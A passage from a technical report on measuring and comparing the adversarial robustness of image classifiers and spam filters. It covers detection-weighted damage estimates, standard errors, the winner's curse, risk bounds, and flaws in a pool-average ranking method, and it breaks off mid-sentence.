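With $T$ = 8, the areas are 4.25 for A and 4.75 for B, so the probabilities of damage are 0.47 and 0.41, and B looks safer. With $T$ = 4, the probabilities are 0.13 and 0.25, and A looks safer. The area changes less abruptly with the limit $T$ than a success rate does, but the operator still has to choose $T$. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) objects to one such measure because the area ignores the planned application. In terms of the formula, using the area means choosing a straight line for Ψ without checking how well the reviewer detects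 changes.

The measure is the Accuracy-Robustness Area, from *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019). It is the area between a model's curve and the accuracy of random guessing, up to the attack size at which the model does no better than guessing. The 2019 paper presents this endpoint as a way to avoid an arbitrary limit, but the endpoint differs from model to model, so no single Ψ reproduces the ranking. It is as if each model had a different reviewer, with laxer reviewers for more robust models. Scionis and colleagues avoid this by measuring every model's area up to the same limit.

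If attacks within $T$ can fool a model on every input, the area equals the average smallest perturbation, which is 4.25 levels for A and 4.75 for B. Carlini and colleagues recommend the average or the median as the most useful single number for attacks without a size limit. Klemenc and Trittenbach object that outliers distort the average. If B's largest perturbation were 80 levels instead of 8, the average would rise from 4.75 to 22.75, but the probability of damage with the lax reviewer would fall only from 0.58 to 0.55, because that reviewer already catches most changes of 8 levels and can't catch many more at 80. The average is also infinite if attacks fail on even one input.

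Any Ψ that falls steadily from 1 to 0 is a mixture of step functions, so the probability of damage is a weighted average of attack success rates at different size limits. The weights are largest at the sizes where the reviewer's success changes fastest. A model whose attack success curve is lower than another's at every size is therefore safer with any such reviewer, and the operator can choose it without measuring Ψ. The shape of Ψ matters to the choice only when the curves cross, as those of A and B do.

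### What "unbiased" and "consistent" cover

Klemenc and Trittenbach prove that their estimator is unbiased, meaning that estimates from many samples of the same size would average out to the true value. They also prove that it is consistent, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. Both properties hold because the estimator is an average of independent scores. The true value is the probability of damage for the assumed attacks, with a known Ψ, on inputs from the same population as the sample.

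The guarantee doesn't extend to stronger attackers. An attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that would work, and larger samples don't tighten that limit. Suppose a better attack could fool model A with a change one level smaller on every picture, and no better attack exists for B. With the watchful reviewer, A's true probability of damage would be 0.29 instead of 0.17, and B would be the safer model at 0.25.

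If the fitted Ψ is off by at most 0.1 at every size, the estimate is off by at most 0.1 times the share of inputs that attacks can fool. Errors in $m$ don't average out exactly, because Ψ is curved. If the true $m$ is 2 and the operator is equally likely to estimate it as 1 or 3, the estimates for A are 0.09 and 0.29, which average 0.19, slightly above the true 0.17.

Inputs may change too. Klemenc and Trittenbach note that attackers with an endless supply of inputs to choose from will probably find one that needs only a very small change. An attacker who always submits the easiest of the four pictures gets past the watchful reviewer 50% of the time with model A and 73% with model B, compared with averages of 17% and 25%. If the assumed attacker can choose inputs this way, the sample should contain the pictures they would pick.

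### Sampling error

Even when all the assumptions hold, another sample of pictures would have given a somewhat different estimate. The standard error measures how much estimates typically vary between samples. For an average of $n$ independent scores between 0 and 1, it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The lowest probability of damage in Klemenc and Trittenbach's experiment was 0.33, from 200 pictures. The bound is then √(0.33 × 0.67/200), or about 0.033, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.26 to 0.40. To halve the margin, the operator needs four times as many pictures. (They had no reviewer and used a stand-in for Ψ that they built from the same pictures, so the formula holds only approximately for their figure.)

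The standard error reaches this bound only if every score is 0 or 1, as in a simulation with a real reviewer. With Ψ, most scores fall in between and vary less. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, uses the actual spread of the scores $s_i$ instead:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\hat p)^2}$$

Suppose the operator tests model A on 200 pictures, and the smallest perturbations are 2, 4, 5 and 6 levels, with 50 pictures at each level. With the lax reviewer's Ψ, the standard error is 0.013, less than half the bound of 0.030. Using a curve instead of the reviewer therefore takes less work and gives a more precise estimate, provided the curve is right.

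Both formulas assume independent inputs. Fifty photographs from the same party, or several crops of one picture, contain less information than the same number of unrelated uploads. Miller groups related questions and adds the covariance within each group to the variance. On one reading test with many questions per passage, this tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. An upload site should group pictures from one source in the same way.

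### Comparing models on the same inputs

To choose between two models, the operator needs the standard error of the difference between them. If each model had its own sample, the variances would add up:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$$

The two leading models in Klemenc and Trittenbach's experiment had estimates of 0.33 and 0.43. If we use the upper bounds as the standard errors, the difference of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.048, so it is only just significant at the 5% level.

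But both models were tested on the same pictures, and a picture that is easy to alter for one is often easy for the other. The operator can subtract the scores picture by picture and calculate the standard error of the differences. With $r$ as the correlation between the two sets of scores, this gives

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\,r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

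This example again uses 200 pictures. The perturbations for A and B are, respectively, 2 and 1 levels on the first quarter of the pictures, 4 and 3 on the second, 5 and 7 on the third, and 6 and 8 on the last. With the lax reviewer, the difference in the probability of damage is 0.19, with a standard error of 0.031 without pairing and 0.017 with pairing. Without pairing, the operator would need more than three times as many pictures for the same precision.

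If both models have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by the fraction $r$, the correlation between their scores. (Miller's worked example with a correlation of 0.5 gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half.) Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two language models that score near 50% on a test of 164 programming problems. Their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level without pairing, but 8 points are enough with it.

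Wang reduces the noise further by averaging several answers to each question, since a language model may answer differently each time. Classifiers usually give the same answer, but attacks with random starting points can find different perturbations on each run. An operator should not average these runs, because an attacker who can see the results keeps the smallest perturbation. For comparisons of more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) replaces the separate paired tests with a single statistical model that also accounts for groups of related questions.

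### Including the uncertainty in Ψ

These standard errors leave out the uncertainty in Ψ, which the operator has fitted to a limited number of verdicts. If the operator has 30 verdicts, spaced as in the earlier example of a detection study, and knows the slope of the curve, the 95% interval for $m$ extends about one level either way. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the estimates when the best guess is $m$ = 2.

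| | $m$ = 1 | $m$ = 2 | $m$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

With 200 pictures, sampling error alone would give A a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.20. The uncertainty in $m$ widens the interval to roughly 0.09 to 0.29. Attacking thousands more pictures would hardly narrow it, so the operator would do better to collect more verdicts. An error in the shared curve moves both models' estimates in the same direction and barely changes the difference between them, so thirty verdicts may be enough to choose a model even though they are far too few to predict its damage.

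A bootstrap combines both kinds of uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Draw $n$ inputs at random from the sample, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep each input's results for all models together.
2. Draw the same number of verdicts as in the detection study, also with replacement, and fit Ψ to them again.
3. Use the new inputs and the new Ψ to calculate every model's probability of damage and the differences between models.
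4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each quantity is its interval.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but useful when the estimator is complicated, as it is when each round refits Ψ. All models must share the same refitted Ψ within a round, because separate fits would make the difference between models look much more uncertain than it is.

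Resampling should keep related data together here too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases. In a detection study where a few reviewers each make many judgments, the operator should resample the reviewers along with their judgments. The same paper cites a finding that typical tests of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so leaving out sources of error is common.

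### Why the chosen model looks too safe

A model can have the lowest estimated probability of damage because it is safe, because the sample happened to suit it, or both. Picking the lowest estimate favours lucky models, so the chosen model's estimate is too low on average, even though each model's estimate is unbiased on its own. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) notes that this bias is worst when there are many close competitors.

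Suppose every candidate model has a true probability of damage of 0.33 and a standard error of 0.033. If the estimates are independent, the lowest estimate will on average be about 0.30 with four candidates, 0.28 with ten and 0.27 with twenty (calculated for this report). Testing all the models on the same pictures reduces this downward bias, because an easy or hard set of pictures then affects all the estimates together.

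For the choice itself this doesn't matter much, since the model with the lowest estimate is still the best guess if all the estimates are about equally precise. But an operator who puts the winner's figure into a budget or a report to a regulator will understate the damage. There are several remedies:

- The operator can choose the model on one half of the pictures and estimate its risk on the other half. With 200 pictures, this raises the standard error of the final estimate from 0.033 to 0.047, and the choice becomes less reliable too.
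- The operator can widen every model's interval until all of them are likely to be right at once. The winner's interval is then valid whichever model wins. With four models, a 95% guarantee requires intervals about 27% wider, and with twenty models about 54%.
- Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction widens the winner's interval only as much as the competition requires. It allows models far behind the leader margins so large that they almost never exceed them, which leaves nearly all of the permitted error for the close competitors. If one model is far ahead, the interval shrinks to the ordinary one. Otherwise it extends further in the unfavourable direction, which for a risk means upwards.

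None of these remedies corrects a wrong Ψ. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a prediction model fits past data almost perfectly, yet the option it ranks best is worthless. Splitting the sample doesn't help, because both halves rely on the same faulty model, and the search for the best option picks one that the model gets wrong. Something similar could happen with detection if the fitted curve falls to zero but tired moderators still miss some very large changes. The damage estimates would then be too low for models that attackers can fool only with such changes, and the operator would be likely to pick one of them. Before installing the chosen model, the operator should show reviewers some of the successful attacks on it and check that they miss about as many as Ψ predicts.

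### Bounds that hold for any distribution

The 95% intervals above rely on an approximation that works for large samples. A cruder bound for independent scores between 0 and 1 needs no such approximation. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the true value exceeds the estimate by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\beta)}{2n}}$$

for all $k$ models in the comparison, including whichever one wins. With 200 pictures and $\beta$ = 5%, this is 0.087 for a single model and 0.105 for four. An estimate of 0.33 for the best of four models therefore supports the claim that its true probability of damage is at most about 0.43, as long as Ψ is correct and fixed before the test.

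*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) bounds a model's risk using the data it was trained on, so no test data is needed. The main case is a band predictor, which returns a range for an unknown quantity instead of a single value. An attacker may move each data point anywhere within a region around it, and the risk is the probability that some point in that region falls outside the band.

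The bound depends on what they call adversarial complexity. This is the number $s$ of training points that an attacker could push outside the band, plus those that the training procedure found to lie exactly on its edge, counting each point once. The first group measures how often the predictor fails on the training data, and the second how closely the training data determined the band, which corrects for overfitting. With $N$ training points and confidence $1-\beta$, the risk lies between two values, $\underline\varepsilon(s)$ and $\overline\varepsilon(s)$, that come from solving a polynomial equation. A simpler but looser formula shows how the upper one behaves:

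$$\overline\varepsilon(s)\le\frac{s}{N}+\frac{2\sqrt{s+1}}{N}\Big(\sqrt{\ln(s+1)}+4+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{1}{\beta}}\Big)+\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\beta}}{N}$$

The first term is the share of training points in the count, and the rest is a safety margin that shrinks as $N$ grows.

The team tried this on flight data from a NASA model aircraft that researchers had repeatedly stalled on purpose. The predictor had to give a range for the wing's lift from the angles at which air met the aircraft. With 1,350 training points and 99.99% confidence, the results were as follows:

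| | Ordinary predictor | Predictor trained for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial complexity | 108 | 14 |
| Bounds on the adversarial risk | 4.8% to 12.0% | 0.20% to 2.93% |
| Rough estimate from four other flights | 7.6% | 1.36% |

Training for robustness cut the upper bound to a quarter of its value but made the band 18% wider. The estimates from other flights fall within the bounds, but they are a weak check because they reflect only natural variation between flights, not an attacker. The researchers wanted to group the points in fours, one from each flight, treat each group as the moves open to one attacker, and count a failure if any of the four fell outside the band. They found no practical way to form the groups, so they multiplied the failure rate for single points by four. The looser formula gives about 23% for the ordinary predictor, nearly twice the exact bound, so it is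 better for understanding the result than for using it.

The bound requires independent training points from a single population, which may have any distribution. The training problem must also be convex, so that the procedure can't get stuck in a false optimum, and the data must not pile up exactly on the edge of the band. If the operator can check exactly which regions stay inside the band, the bound covers every change within the region, not just those that known attacks find. The polynomial form of the band made this exact check possible for the flight data.

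Neural networks that classify pictures don't meet these requirements, because their training problem is not convex and nobody can search the whole region around a picture exactly. Campi and colleagues also say that their condition on the data is harder to guarantee for classifiers, because a label takes only a few values. They expect recent work on non-convex problems to extend the method to classifiers but leave this for later. The bound also assumes the step-function Ψ, which treats every change within the region as equally dangerous, so it can't account for a reviewer who catches some changes and misses others.

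The team extended its bound to a changed population, which the estimator's guarantee does not cover. The operator has to know an upper limit $\mu$ on the average distance by which points would have to shift to turn the old population into the new one. If the attacker's region is a ball of radius $R$, the risk in the new population is at most $\overline\varepsilon(s)+\mu/R$. A larger $R$ reduces the second term but increases $s$, so the operator can try several values and keep the one with the lowest bound, though this slightly lowers the confidence. In an example with 500 random points in a disc of radius 1 and $\mu$ = 0.001, the best of 30 radii gave a bound of 21%. The actual risk under one deliberately unfavourable shift of the population was 7%.

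## Ranking models without data on detection

An operator who has simulated the attacks but has nobody to judge the altered pictures can't fit Ψ. Klemenc and Trittenbach expect this mostly in academic benchmarks, where a study with human reviewers is often beyond the scope and researchers may not even know roughly how large a change has to be before someone notices it. For such cases they propose a stand-in, the pool-average detector, which they build from the models in the comparison. If $S_j$ is the attack success curve of model $j$ and there are $J$ models, the stand-in is

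$$\Psi_{\text{pool}}(\tau)=1-\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}S_j(\tau)$$

Suppose that, averaged over all the models, changes of up to 4 brightness levels can fool a model on 30% of pictures. Under the stand-in curve, 70% of changes of 4 levels then go undetected. The curve never rises with the size of the change, so it at least has the right shape for a detection curve. The operator puts the curve into the usual estimator, which averages Ψ over a model's smallest successful perturbations.

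Klemenc and Trittenbach justify the stand-in by assuming that the models are, on average, about as sensitive to adversarial changes as a detector would be. They offer no evidence for this, and it is hard to see why it should hold, since the size of change that makes a network fail depends on how its developers trained it, which has no obvious connection to the eyesight, screens or tiredness of the moderators who have to notice the change. Klemenc and Trittenbach claim only that the result allows a relative comparison of models.

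### Counting the larger perturbations

The operator doesn't need to draw any curves. With $I$ inputs and $J$ models, the simulation gives a list of $I \times J$ smallest successful perturbations, some of them infinite. Let $W(\tau)$ be the number of entries in this list that are larger than $\tau$. Then $\Psi_{\text{pool}}(\tau)$ is $W(\tau)/(IJ)$, and the score of model $j$ is

$$\hat p_j=\frac{1}{I^2J}\sum_{i=1}^{I}W\big(d_{\mathcal{A}}(x_i,M_j)\big)$$

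This gives a short algorithm:

1. Run all the attacks on every input and model, and record the smallest success, or infinity if there is none.
2. Put the results for all models into one list and sort it from largest to smallest.
3. For each finite perturbation of the model in question, count the entries that are larger.
4. Add up these counts and divide by $I^2J$.

Take models A and B from before, with smallest perturbations of 2, 4, 5 and 6 levels for A and 1, 3, 7 and 8 for B. The list has eight entries. A's counts are 6, 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 15, and B's are 7, 5, 1 and 0, which add up to 13. Dividing by 4² × 2 = 32 gives 0.47 for A and 0.41 for B, so B looks safer. (The calculations with invented models in this section come from no source.)

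The printed version contains two errors that would make the result wrong. One is in the equation, where the sum runs to $J$, the number of models, instead of $I$, the number of inputs. In the example, the sum would then stop after two pictures and give 0.31 for A and 0.38 for B, which reverses the ranking.

The pseudocode resets the smallest distance once per model instead of once per input, and it never clears the stored picture. If the smallest distances for A's pictures are 2, 4, 5 and 6, in that order, the code stores the altered first picture and then finds no distance below 2 on the second. It therefore records the distance between the altered first picture and the original second one. These are different photographs, so they probably differ by more than a hundred levels somewhere. A would seem almost impossible to fool on every picture after the first. The code would work correctly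 if the order were 6, 5, 4, 2.

Klemenc and Trittenbach's published results can't have come from the code as printed. With 200 pictures in random order, only about six would set a new minimum (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/200 = 5.9), so recorded attack success at small sizes would stay around 3%, but the paper reports up to 100%. Anyone who implements the method from the paper should correct both errors and count list positions from zero, since counting from one makes every position one too high.

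### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Klemenc and Trittenbach tried the method on four public CIFAR-10 networks from around 2020 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Baseline had no special protection. Engstrom-Robust used adversarial training, Rice-Overfit combined it with measures against overfitting, and Carmon-Semi added unlabelled pictures to the training data.

The 24 attack configurations used three methods. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes a picture in repeated small steps that make the network's output worse, keeping the total change within the limit. PGD with Adam uses the Adam algorithm to adapt the step sizes. DeepFool estimates where the nearest boundary between classes lies and moves the picture toward it. Klemenc and Trittenbach ran every attack on 200 test pictures and measured the size of the changes by the ℓ∞ norm.

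| Model | Pool-average score | Fooled within 2/255 | Fooled within 8/255 | Smallest perturbation in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.76 | 70% | 100% | 0.00018 |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 16% | 48% | 0.00020 |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 20% | 42% | 0.00119 |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 13% | 33% | 0.00095 |

According to Klemenc and Trittenbach, Carmon-Semi had the lowest attack success curve at every size of change. Any detector that catches larger changes more often would therefore rank it first, so its ranking doesn't test the pool-average detector. The detector matters only for the two middle models, whose curves cross and which the method scores at 0.43 and 0.44. A sample of 200 pictures is too small to distinguish these scores. The standard error of their difference is about 0.03 without pairing, and would still be about 0.01 if the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.9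 (this report's own estimate).

The paper's case against fixed size limits relies on the same two models. Engstrom-Robust looks safer at 2 levels and Rice-Overfit at 8, but the differences are only 8 and 12 pictures out of 200, which chance could easily produce. RobustBench's table from late 2020, which includes all four networks, is better evidence that the order changes. There, Engstrom-Robust is more accurate than Rice-Overfit on unaltered pictures (87.03% against 85.34%) and less accurate under attacks of up to 8 levels (49.25% against 53.42%).

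The last column of the table gives a third order, with Rice-Overfit first. Each value in that column comes from a single picture, the one easiest to attack, and cannot grow as more pictures are sampled. Klemenc and Trittenbach include this measure as an example of an unreliable one. Even the largest of the four values, 0.00119 of the brightness range, is 0.3 of one brightness level. Ordinary image files store whole levels, so saving the altered picture would turn it back into the original.

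RobustBench's figures also help to judge how strong the 24 attack configurations were:

| Model | Wrong without an attack (RobustBench) | Fooled within 8/255 by AutoAttack (RobustBench) | Fooled within 8/255 in the 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Engstrom-Robust | 13.0% | 50.8% | 48% |
| Rice-Overfit | 14.7% | 46.6% | 42% |
| Carmon-Semi | 10.3% | 40.5% | 33% |

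AutoAttack fooled all three protected networks more often than the 24 configurations did. The difference is largest for Carmon-Semi, whose lead over Rice-Overfit shrinks from 9 points to 6. Some of this may be due to chance in the choice of 200 pictures, but the networks rank in the same order.

The first column of RobustBench figures points to another problem. The 2023 experiment counted any wrong label as a success and apparently did not exclude pictures that the network gets wrong even without an attack. If so, about three-quarters of the successes against the protected networks within 2 levels were probably ordinary errors. These pictures count almost fully towards the score, because hardly any model needs a smaller change than they do.

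### What the score means

The pool-average score is the probability that attackers can fool the model being scored on a random test picture with a smaller change than they need to fool a random model from the pool on a separately chosen test picture. For model A, this happens in 15 of the 32 possible pairings.

Each pairing of two different entries in the list has one smaller member, so without ties it adds to the total exactly once. With $N = I \times J$ entries, the average score of all the models is therefore always

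$$\frac{N-1}{2N}$$

which is 0.44 for the eight entries of A and B and 0.499 for the 800 entries of the CIFAR-10 experiment. The four published scores average 0.49. A small number of ties would explain the difference, because a tie counts for neither side.

The average score stays near one half however dangerous the models are. An operator who tested a single model on 200 pictures would get a score of 0.4975, whether the model was excellent or useless. The method uses only the order of the perturbations, so changing their sizes without changing their order leaves the scores the same. If attackers found a way to fool all four CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations a tenth as large, no score would change, but a real moderator would miss far more of the attacks.

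Carmon-Semi's score of 0.33 is therefore not a probability of real damage. Multiplying it by a cost of €200 would not give the expected damage per attempt. The scores also can't go into the break-even formula for the attack share, which needs the true difference in the probability of damage. Scores from different comparisons aren't comparable either, because they depend on the pool of models. For example, suppose the easiest picture to attack for one model needs a larger change than the hardest picture for any of its rivals. In a large sample without ties, that model scores 0.25 in a pool of two and 0.125 in a pool of four, because the pool always includes the model itself.

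Klemenc and Trittenbach show that the score converges as the sample grows by resampling between 20 and 200 pictures, 50 times at each size. With the pool-average detector, however, the score converges to a model's standing within the pool. Their proof that the estimator is unbiased and consistent for the probability of damage requires the real Ψ.

The published figures allow a rough comparison of the stand-in with people. Averaged over the four networks, attacks succeeded on 30% of pictures within 2 levels and on 56% within 8, so the stand-in misses 70% of changes of 2 levels and 44% of changes of 8. In Redgrave and Czajka's trial with bird photographs, people missed fewer than 20% of changes of 8 levels. The trial didn't use CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, so it doesn't settle how people would do on them, but it suggests that the stand-in may miss far too many changes of 8 levels.

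### How a third model reverses the ranking

Suppose the operator adds a weak model, C, to the comparison. Attackers can fool C with changes of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 levels. Nobody would install C, and A and B are the same as before.

| | A and B compared | A, B and C compared |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Model B | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Model C | | 0.71 |

Adding C makes A the safer model instead of B. All of C's perturbations are smaller than A's smallest, so A's counts still add up to 15. B's total rises from 13 to 17 because attackers need only 1 level on B's easiest picture, which is less than any of C's four perturbations. The divisor rises from 32 to 48 for both models, which gives 15/48 for A and 17/48 for B.

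Adding C has also changed the imagined reviewer:

| Perturbation size | Model that needs it | Ψ from A and B | Ψ from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 2 | A | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 4 | A | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | A | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 6 | A | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 7 | B | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 8 | B | 0 | 0 |

With only A and B in the pool, the stand-in misses half of all changes of 4 to 5 levels. Adding C lowers that size to 2 to 3 levels, making the stand-in a much more watchful reviewer. As the logistic curves showed earlier, the comparison favours A when this size is below about 3.9 levels and B when it is above, so adding C changes the favoured model from B to A.

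More generally, a new model helps A against B if its perturbations fall at sizes where A's attack success curve is lower than B's. A new model that attackers can fool only with changes of more than 8 levels, or not at all, raises both totals equally, so it can't reverse the order. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Baseline has a similar effect to C. Attacks fool it mostly with changes of 2 levels or less, where Engstrom-Robust seems to do better than Rice-Overfit. Adding more unprotected networks would probably have favoured Engstrom-Robust and might have put it first, since the gap was only 0.01.

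*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) traces reversals like this to work in decision analysis by Belton and Gear, who showed in 1983 that adding an irrelevant option can reverse how a widely used decision method orders the existing ones. The same problem has occurred in language-model rankings. HELM, Stanford's collection of public tests, used to rank models by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) found that HELM's top two models, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether the comparison included the weaker Cohere Medium. Cohere XXL tended to beat Cohere Medium on every test, while other models beat Cohere Medium on only some.

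*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* points out that a developer could exploit this by entering many slightly worse copies of its own model. This trick works poorly on the pool-average score. HELM compares models on the same test, where the original always beats its copy, but the pool-average score compares perturbations across different pictures, so a model loses to its near-copy about half the time. With enough pictures, adding near-copies of the weaker of two models would help the stronger one. But a vendor who knew the two attack success curves could still submit a model like C.

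Relative scores are better at resisting another kind of manipulation, which is training a model on the tests. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put it in first place. On a set of 24 tests with 4,507 models, the median was 22 tests under mean win rate, a relative score, and 13 under a plain average of the scores. However, their calculation keeps the list of competitors fixed, and the pool-average score is vulnerable to changes in that list.

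### Comparing only two models at a time

One way to keep C from affecting the comparison is to test A and B alone. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, recommend this instead of a common significance test that ranks all the classifiers in a study together. They compared naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, with a refinement called hidden naive Bayes on 54 datasets. They then added each of the ten possible pairs from a group of five other classifiers. When all four classifiers were ranked together, the difference between the original two was significant with only seven of the ten pairs. A test that used only the original two classifiers' results gave the same answer whichever pair was added.

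Pairwise comparisons of several models can form a cycle. Suppose attackers need changes of 2, 4 and 9 levels to fool model D, 1, 6 and 8 for E, and 3, 5 and 7 for F. D needs a larger change than E in five of the nine pairings, and the same is true of E against F and F against D, so no model is the safest. The pool-average score avoids the cycle but can't rank the models either, because it gives all three 0.44. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes this dilemma for benchmarks in general. Methods that combine ranks avoid cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on a third. In one of the paper's examples, adding Llama-2 changes the order near the top.

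Comparing only A and B does not settle the question of detection either. B needs a larger change than A in nine of sixteen pairings, but a watchful reviewer would still let more damage through with B than with A.

### Fixing the detector in advance

The operator can keep the pool-average detector from changing by choosing a reference pool before the comparison and calculating Ψ from it once. If the reference pool is A and B, then C scores 0.88 when it arrives, while A stays at 0.47 and B at 0.41. Later candidates are scored on the same scale, and a vendor can't influence the ranking by submitting extra models. The choice of reference pool still decides the winner. If the pool is A, B and C, A wins permanently. The operator should therefore compare the resulting curve with what is known about detection, and publish the list of reference models with the scores.

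Stating a Ψ directly is simpler, even if it is partly a guess. Since Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted most changes of 4 levels, an operator might choose a logistic curve with a slope of 1 that falls to one half at 3 levels. The probability of damage is then 0.29 for A and 0.35 for B, regardless of which other candidates are considered. Anyone who disagrees with the curve can propose another, which is much harder when the curve comes from a list of models. Similarly, in *HELM Capabilities*, Xu, Mai and Liang (2025) replaced mean win rate with the mean of each model's own scores, partly because the win rate depended on which models were compared. They also objected that small differences in scores could reverse ranks.

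If the operator can't defend a single curve, a range of curves shows whether the choice depends on it. For A and B, the size at which the reviewer misses half of all changes decides the ranking, but so does the slope $b$ of the curve:

| Slope $b$ | A is safer if the reviewer misses half of all changes at |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (gradual) | less than 2.7 levels |
| 1 | less than 3.9 levels |
| 2 (steep) | less than 4.4 levels |

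An operator who is confident that the halfway point is below 2.7 levels can choose A, and one who is confident it is above 4.4 can choose B, whichever of these slopes is right. In between, the simulation can't show which model is better without data on detection. The table shows that the most useful data would be verdicts on changes of 3 to 4 levels. About 100 of them would estimate the reviewer's miss rate at those sizes to within roughly 10 percentage points, which is a small study compared with measuring the whole curve.

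## How the choice changes with the attacker's capabilities

Every estimate so far has assumed one particular attacker. An operator who is unsure about that attacker can increase one of the assumed capabilities in steps, recomputing each model's probability of damage at each step, until the assumed attacker is stronger than any the operator expects. The operator then marks the points at which a different model becomes the safest.

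| Capability | How the operator varies it | What the operator has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change the attacker can make | Ignore successes above a limit, then raise the limit | Only the final sum |
| Knowledge of the model | Move from attacks on substitute models to trial and error, then to full access | The attacks |
| Number of queries | Stop each attack after 100, 1,000 or 10,000 queries | Only the final sum, if the simulation saved intermediate results |
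| Control of training data | Add the attacker's examples until they make up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data | Training, then the attacks |

A limit on the size of the change can come from the attacker's own purpose. For example, a spammer who alters too many words no longer has an advertisement. If $L$ is the limit, the probability of damage includes only the successes within it:

$$\hat p(L)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,d_i\le L}\Psi(d_i)$$

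Take models A and B again, with smallest perturbations of 2, 4, 5 and 6 levels for A and 1, 3, 7 and 8 for B, and the lax reviewer, who misses half of all changes of 6 levels. (Calculations with invented models in this section come from no source.)

| Limit, in levels | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

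A is safer if the attacker can change pixels by at most 4 levels; otherwise, B is safer. The operator only needs to know whether the attacker's limit is above 4 levels, not its exact value.

Giving attackers more capability never lowers the damage, because they can leave it unused, but it can increase the damage much more for some models than for others. For example, the defence PixelDefend looked 28 points better than adversarial training until Uesato and colleagues ran a stronger attack, which eliminated its lead.

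Testing one capability at a time can miss combinations that change which model is safer. Suppose an attacker has a 0.10 probability of doing damage against model C and 0.20 against model D. Extra queries raise these to 0.18 and 0.22, and poisoned training data raises them to 0.19 and 0.23, so C remains safer in both tests. An attacker with both capabilities might have a probability of 0.45 against C and 0.26 against D, which would make D safer. If one attacker could plausibly have two capabilities, the operator should also test them together.

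### The framework of Biggio, Fumera and Roli

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) describes this kind of test in general form. It first appeared in a journal in 2014, so its classifiers are now of historical interest. Biggio, Fumera and Roli objected that ordinary testing assumes future inputs will resemble past ones, which is false when an attacker adapts to the classifier. Since nobody can predict which attacks will come, they wanted designers to simulate the likely ones before deploying a classifier.

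Their description of an attacker has four parts:

- **Goal.** Attackers may want to get harmful inputs accepted, block legitimate users, or extract confidential information. They may care about one particular input or about as many as possible.
- **Knowledge.** Attackers may know the training data, the features that the classifier uses, the learning algorithm, the fitted parameters, or the classifier's answers to their queries.
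- **Capability.** Attackers may control training data, inputs in use, or both. The designer has to state how many inputs they control, which features they can change, and by how much.
- **Strategy.** This follows from the other three, if attackers choose the best available way to reach their goal.

The designer then turns the description into test data. If $a_y$ is the share of inputs of class $y$ that the attacker has altered, the inputs of that class follow the mixture

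$$p(x\mid y)=a_y\,p_{\text{attack}}(x\mid y)+(1-a_y)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(x\mid y)$$

A set of simulated attacks can stand in for $p_{\text{attack}}$ when no formula for it exists. The mixture also gives the attack share π, which is the average of the $a_y$ weighted by how common each class is. If half of all e-mail is spam and spammers alter all of it, π is one half.

### Eight spam filters

Biggio and colleagues used the framework to choose between eight spam filters. Each filter adds up the weights of the listed words in a message and blocks the message if the total is high enough. Four filters learned their weights by logistic regression and four with a linear support vector machine. The four filters for each method used 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, respectively. The researchers trained all eight on 10,000 e-mails from a public 2007 collection and tested them on the next 10,000.

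The simulated spammer knows every weight and may change a fixed number of words per message. The best attack is easy to compute:

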